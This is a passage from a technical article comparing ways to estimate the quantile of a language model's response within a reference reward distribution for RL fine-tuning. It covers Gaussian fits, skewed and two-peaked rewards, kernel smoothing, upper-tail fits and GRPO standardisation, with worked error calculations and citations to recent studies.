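The first term has variance $1/k$. The relative error of $s$ has variance $1/(2k)$, so the second term has variance $z^2/(2k)$. For Gaussian samples, $m$ and $s$ are independent and the two variances add up. A small error in $z$ changes $\Phi(z)$ by $\varphi(z)$ times that error, where $\varphi$ is the normal density, so

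$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat p] \approx \frac{\varphi(z)^2\,(1 + z^2/2)}{k}.$$

Dividing the counting variance $p(1-p)/k$ by the Gaussian fit's variance gives the number of samples counting needs for each sample the Gaussian fit needs. The standard deviations in the table are for 16 reference samples.

| $z$ | True quantile | Standard deviation, counting | Standard deviation, Gaussian fit | Samples needed by counting, relative to the fit |
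|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.091 | 0.074 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.037 | 0.023 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 12 |

For most responses, fitting a Gaussian requires only modestly fewer samples than counting. The difference is large only for responses with the highest rewards, because counting depends on rare high-reward samples, while the fit extrapolates from the ordinary rewards in the middle of the distribution.

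The formula is rough for small $k$, especially far from the median, where it gives the largest saving. At $z = 3$, the true share of reference samples above the response is 0.13%. With 16 samples, the Gaussian fit estimates this share at 0.30% on average, because draws with an unusually large $s$ greatly inflate the estimate. Numerical integration over $m$ and $s$ shows that the fit's mean squared error is about a third of counting's, while the formula gives a twelfth. At the median, the formula is already close with 16 samples.

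Very small samples also make ordinary responses look exceptional. Only 1% of the reference policy's own responses should get a quantile above 0.99, but about 2% do when the Gaussian is fit to 16 samples, 5% with five samples, and 15% with two. A developer can correct this by dividing $z$ by $\sqrt{1+1/k}$ and replacing $\Phi$ with the distribution function of Student's t with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. For Gaussian rewards, this makes the quantiles of reference samples exactly uniform, but it also moves the estimates for truly exceptional responses even further towards the middle. Both the Gaussian fit and the correction need at least two samples, because a standard deviation can't be estimated from one.

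### Skewed rewards

These savings depend on the rewards being Gaussian. Suppose rewards instead follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long right tail. Its standard deviation is also 1, so with unlimited samples the fit converges to $m = s = 1$.

| Reward | $z$ | True quantile | Gaussian answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
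| 3 | 2 | 0.950 | 0.977 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.982 | 0.9987 |

If rewards actually follow an exponential distribution, the worst possible response would seem to beat 16% of reference samples under the Gaussian assumption, though it beats none. At three standard deviations above the mean ($z = 3$), the Gaussian estimate of the share of samples with a higher reward is 0.13%, but the true share is 1.8%, so the response looks about 14 times rarer than it is. In best-of-8, a response with the mean reward should have 4% of the top response's weight, but under the Gaussian assumption it gets 0.8%.

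Taking more samples doesn't reduce these errors, because they are bias. At the mean reward, the Gaussian fit has a squared bias of 0.0175 and a variance of about $0.159/k$ with $k$ samples, compared with a variance of $0.233/k$ for counting. The two methods have the same squared error at about four samples, and counting is better with more. This crossing point is only approximate, because the formulas are inaccurate for so few samples. With 16 samples, the typical error is 0.17 for the Gaussian fit and 0.12 for counting.

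Skew also changes the sampling error. If $a$ is the skewness of the rewards and $b$ their kurtosis, a measure of how much of the spread comes from extreme values, the variance of $\hat z$ is

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(1 + a z + \frac{(b-1)z^2}{4}\right).$$

A Gaussian has $a = 0$ and $b = 3$, which recovers the earlier formula. The exponential has $a = 2$ and $b = 9$, so at $z = 3$ the bracketed term is 25, compared with 5.5 for the Gaussian.

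How much this bias harms training depends on whether all prompts share it. If rewards were exponential on every prompt, the Gaussian estimate would be a fixed increasing function of the true quantile, and the policy would optimise a different transformation from the intended one. The problem is more serious if rewards are exponential on some prompts and follow the mirror image of that distribution on others. A response with the mean reward then has a true quantile of 0.63 on the first kind of prompt and 0.37 on the second, but the fit gives 0.50 on both. The estimates therefore lose the comparability between prompts that quantiles were meant to provide.

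### Rewards with two peaks

On a mathematics problem that the reference policy solves half the time, a reward model may give rewards around 2 to correct solutions and around −2 to wrong ones. If each group is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, the whole distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.06.

Almost no reference samples have rewards between −1 and 1, so the true quantile rises only from 0.49 to 0.51 over that range, while the Gaussian estimate rises from 0.31 to 0.69. For high rewards, the Gaussian estimate is too low, whereas in the exponential case it is too high. A response with reward 3 beats 98.9% of reference samples, but its estimated quantile is only 0.93. At a reward of 1, counting again needs about four samples to match the Gaussian estimate's accuracy.

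A pass/fail reward is the extreme case of a non-Gaussian reward. If the reference policy passes one time in ten, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The Gaussian assumption then puts a pass at the quantile $\Phi(3) = 0.9987$ and a failure at 0.37. The true quantiles, counting ties at half weight, are 0.95 and 0.45.

### What reward distributions look like

Evidence on how often rewards are close to Gaussian comes mostly from work on best-of-N sampling at inference time. In *AdaBoN*, Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) wanted to divide a fixed number of generations between prompts, giving more to those where extra samples would raise the best reward most. This required estimating each prompt's reward distribution. They paired four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with three reward models and examined reward histograms for prompts from three datasets. The distributions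 were mostly smooth, had a few peaks, and were sometimes skewed.

They tested the Gaussian assumption directly. In the main setting, they drew 90 samples per prompt and used the estimated distributions to allocate another 30 per prompt on average. Gaussian fits and skew-normal fits, which add a parameter for asymmetry, both gave worse allocations than kernel smoothing for most of the pairs and datasets. The test measured whether the allocation beat an equal split, not how accurate the quantiles were. It is still relevant because the value of an extra sample depends mostly on the upper tail, which is also the part that matters for a well-trained policy.

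The direction of the skew depends on the models. Raman and colleagues found a left skew on the vast majority of prompts when they paired Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the reward model ArmoRM, and clearly less of it when they paired the same language model with the other two reward models. Matrenok and colleagues used ArmoRM with other language models in their chat experiments, and describe their reference rewards as having a right tail. So a developer who chooses a skewed distribution for a reward model can't assume it will still fit when the language model changes.

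Matrenok and colleagues also warn that assuming a specific distribution "could introduce significant errors". They are referring to the normaliser $Z$ for raw rewards, which depends on the far tail of the reward distribution when $\beta$ is small. For the exponential rewards above and $\beta = 0.1$, the Gaussian formula $\beta \log Z = \mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ gives 6, but the true $Z$ is infinite. A quantile estimate, however, only needs the assumed distribution to be accurate near the reward of the response being evaluated.

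The most detailed study of individual distributions is more favourable to the Gaussian, but only for the upper tail. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to generate solutions to AIME 2024 competition problems and a Skywork reward model to score them. They sampled 5,000 completions of each of two partial solutions and compared the sorted rewards with the values that a fitted Gaussian predicts, using $R^2$, where 1 means perfect agreement.

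| | Gaussian fitted to all rewards | Truncated Gaussian fitted to the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| First partial solution | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| Second partial solution | 0.971 | 0.999 |

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks because both sets of values are in increasing order, so they agree well almost whatever the shape. Even a uniform distribution would score about 0.95. The second column is more convincing, because an exponential tail would score about 0.97 on that comparison. For nine more partial solutions, Li and colleagues plotted the fits without reporting numbers. The main part of the distribution was skewed and had several peaks, while the top fifth followed a Gaussian curve.

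These samples all continue the same first 100 tokens. The reward distribution for a whole prompt is a mixture over many such openings, and a mixture of distributions with Gaussian tails may not have a Gaussian tail. The study also covers only one small model and one kind of task.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found that the upper tail of the reward distribution differed widely between prompts. They sampled 1,024 responses to each of 500 AlpacaFarm instructions from a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and estimated how heavy each prompt's upper tail was. They call a tail heavy when many responses have rewards close to the maximum of a bounded scale. More commonly, a heavy tail is one that falls off so slowly that extreme values dominate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso use the term this way in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), where they argue that a KL penalty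 does not protect against reward errors with such tails.

A single extreme reward can ruin a Gaussian fit. Suppose 15 of 16 reference rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, and the last sample is a broken text with reward −20. The fitted mean falls to −1.25 and the standard deviation rises to 5.1, so the estimate for a response with reward 2 drops from 0.98 to 0.74. One outlier can change an estimate based on counting by at most 1/16. A developer could fit the curve to the median and the interquartile range instead, which resist outliers. But the median of Gaussian samples has 1.6 times the variance of the mean, so the fit would lose its entire advantage over counting in the middle of the scale.

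### Sharing the standard deviation between prompts

Much of the fit's sampling error for high rewards comes from error in $s$. If all prompts had the same spread of rewards, a developer could estimate a single standard deviation $\sigma$ from all of them and estimate only the mean separately for each prompt. The variance would fall to $\varphi(z)^2/k$, which is a third of its previous value at $z = 2$.

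With a known $\sigma$, it is also possible to remove the bias for small samples completely. The estimate

$$\hat p(y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(y) - m}{\sigma\sqrt{1 - 1/k}}\right)$$

has the true quantile as its expectation for every Gaussian reward distribution with that spread. As $k$ approaches 1 the denominator shrinks to zero, and the estimate becomes 1 if the response beats the single sample and 0 if it loses, which is plain counting. So for one sample, the Gaussian assumption adds nothing unless the developer accepts some bias.

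It does help with two samples. The standard deviation of this estimate is 0.29 at the median, compared with 0.35 for counting, and about 0.06 at $z = 2$, compared with 0.11. J-BOND draws two anchor samples for each of 128 prompts in a batch, and the differences within those pairs would be enough to estimate a common $\sigma$ to within about 6%. This would require no extra generations and would work with a moving anchor, but BOND does not include this experiment.

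A standard deviation estimated from a prompt's own $k$ samples has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2k}$, or 18% for 16 samples. A single value shared across prompts is more accurate if the true standard deviations typically differ from it by less than that. If they differ by more, the shared value causes a bias that more samples for the prompt don't remove. For example, if a prompt's true standard deviation is 1.5 times the shared value, a response at quantile 0.977 would be assigned 0.9987.

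A network can predict the mean and the standard deviation from the prompt instead. The natural loss for a reference reward $r'$ is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density,

$$\log \sigma(x) + \frac{(r' - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma(x)^2},$$

up to a constant. One reference sample per prompt gives a correct gradient on average, as with BOND's classifier. As with quantile regression, the network never sees the response, so its estimates follow the reward order. In exchange it takes on both kinds of error, those of an imperfect predictor and those of the wrong shape. A predicted mean that is half a standard deviation too low moves a median response from 0.50 to 0.69, about the error to be expected from a mean over four reference samples.

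### Kernel smoothing

Kernel smoothing makes a weaker assumption, namely that the distribution is smooth. It places a small Gaussian of width $h$ on each reference reward and averages them:

$$\hat p_h(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(y) - r(y_i)}{h}\right).$$

As $h$ shrinks to zero, this becomes the counting estimate. Raman and colleagues choose the width by Scott's rule, $h = s\,k^{-1/5}$, so it narrows as samples accumulate. Their paper omits the minus sign in the exponent. With 90 samples, the correct width is $0.41s$, but the printed formula gives $2.5s$. If rewards are Gaussian, that larger width would lower the estimate for a response at quantile 0.977 to about 0.77.

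For 16 Gaussian rewards, smoothing reduces the error at the median from 0.125 to about 0.09. At $z = 2$ it barely reduces the error, because it also pulls the estimate down by 0.02 on average, which cancels the reduction in noise. The method's advantage is that its error stays moderate when rewards are not Gaussian. For exponential rewards, a response with the mean reward has a true quantile of 0.63. Assuming a Gaussian gives 0.50, while the method's average estimate is about 0.58 with 16 samples and 0.60 with 90.

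Raman and colleagues' whole procedure took less than a tenth of a second on average for a batch of five prompts, while generating the text took minutes. They expect the smoothness assumption to fail when the reward can take only a few values.

Kernel smoothing is weakest beyond the highest reference reward, where the estimate depends only on the chosen width. Li and colleagues reject it for this reason and prefer to fit the tail alone. Their objection is consistent with the finding that kernel smoothing beat Gaussian fits, because a Gaussian fitted to all the rewards is thrown off by the main part of the distribution, which isn't Gaussian. Neither paper compares kernel smoothing with a tail fit experimentally.

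### Fitting only the upper tail

The method of Li and colleagues predicts the highest reward among $N$ samples from a much smaller number, but the same fit gives quantiles. It works as follows:

1. Take the top tenth of the reference rewards and compute their mean $m_{\text{tail}}$ and standard deviation $s_{\text{tail}}$.
2. Find the full Gaussian whose own top tenth would have these values. Its parameters are $\hat\sigma = 2.43\,s_{\text{tail}}$ and $\hat\mu = m_{\text{tail}} - 1.755\,\hat\sigma$.
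3. For a response in the top tenth, estimate the quantile as $\Phi((r(y)-\hat\mu)/\hat\sigma)$. For any other response, use the count.

If the top tenth of rewards has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.4, the fitted Gaussian has mean 3.29 and standard deviation 0.97. A response with reward 6 then has an estimated quantile of 0.997, regardless of how the lower nine tenths are distributed.

The drawback is that the fit uses only a tenth of the samples. With 16 reference samples, one or two would remain, and even the 200 that Amini and colleagues drew would leave only 20. In their search experiments, Li and colleagues estimated tails from 20 to 65 samples, so each fit used only two to seven rewards. They used the predictions to decide which partial solution to continue. With a budget of 500 generations per problem, this reached a total reward of 91.2 over the 30 AIME problems, compared with 61.5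 when they chose the partial solution with the highest average reward. Even very noisy tail estimates were evidently useful for that choice. But the comparison method does not use the spread of the rewards, so an ordinary Gaussian fit to all the samples might have captured part of the gain.

Hsu and colleagues use a different tail model for rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They assume that the share of responses within a distance $u$ of the maximum is $u^{1/\kappa}$, which makes the quantile

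$$p(y) = 1 - (1 - r(y))^{1/\kappa}.$$

The Hill estimator obtains $\kappa$ from the $K$ highest rewards. It divides the distance between the maximum and the $(K+1)$-th highest reward by the distance between the maximum and each of the top $K$, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. Its relative error is about $1/\sqrt{K}$. Here $K$ is the square root of the number of samples, so the error is about 18% with 1,024 samples and 50% with 16.

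Small errors in $\kappa$ have large effects. At $\kappa = 0.1$, about the median in Hsu and colleagues' AlpacaFarm experiment, 0.1% of responses score above 0.5. At $\kappa = 0.2$, 3% would. They describe the estimator as noisy below 50 samples and note that it can be inaccurate when the reward distribution has several peaks. It also needs a known maximum reward, which many reward models don't have.

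The closest thing to a training result with a fitted distribution shape comes from Amini and colleagues, who used a curve for Reddit summaries that amounts to a Gumbel distribution. A Gumbel and a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation differ sharply in the upper tail. For a response three standard deviations above the mean, 1.2% of reference samples score higher under the Gumbel and 0.13% under the Gaussian. With $N = 100$, as in that experiment, switching between the two would change the response's best-of-N weight relative to the top response by a factor of almost three.

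### Standardised rewards and the inverse-normal transformation

The standardisation in GRPO is easy to confuse with the Gaussian estimator because it also uses a mean and a standard deviation. In its usual form, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It trains on the result, $z$, directly, without applying $\Phi$. It therefore does not estimate the share of responses that a given response beats, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the reward distribution.

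The size of reward differences still matters in GRPO. Among 16 responses, one that is far better than the rest can reach a $z$ of almost 4, whereas its quantile can't exceed 1. Standardisation cancels any shift or rescaling applied to all rewards for a prompt, but cubing the rewards still changes $z$. GRPO also compares each response with a different group, which is sampled from the current policy and includes the response itself.

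The other is the inverse-normal transformation, one of the functions that QRPO's framework allows to be applied to the quantile. It applies $\Phi^{-1}$ to the estimated quantile $p(y)$, which is usually computed by counting. Reference quantiles are uniform for any continuous reward distribution, so the transformed rewards of reference samples follow a standard normal distribution exactly, however skewed the raw rewards were. The normaliser is also known, with $\beta \log Z = 1/(2\beta)$, or 5 at $\beta = 0.1$.

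The Gaussian estimator computes a response's rank from its raw reward by assuming that rewards are Gaussian. The inverse-normal transformation starts from the rank and assigns the reward that would have that rank in a standard normal distribution. This transformed reward equals $z$ only when the raw rewards are Gaussian. With exponential rewards, the response with reward 4 has $z = 3$, but its inverse-normal reward is 2.09 because its reward is higher than those of 98.2% of reference samples.

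The transformation does not make the quantile easier to estimate. It is infinite at both 0 and 1, so a developer who estimates quantiles by counting samples needs a rule for responses that beat every reference sample and for those that beat none. With 16 samples, the highest finite value is $\Phi^{-1}(15/16) = 1.53$.
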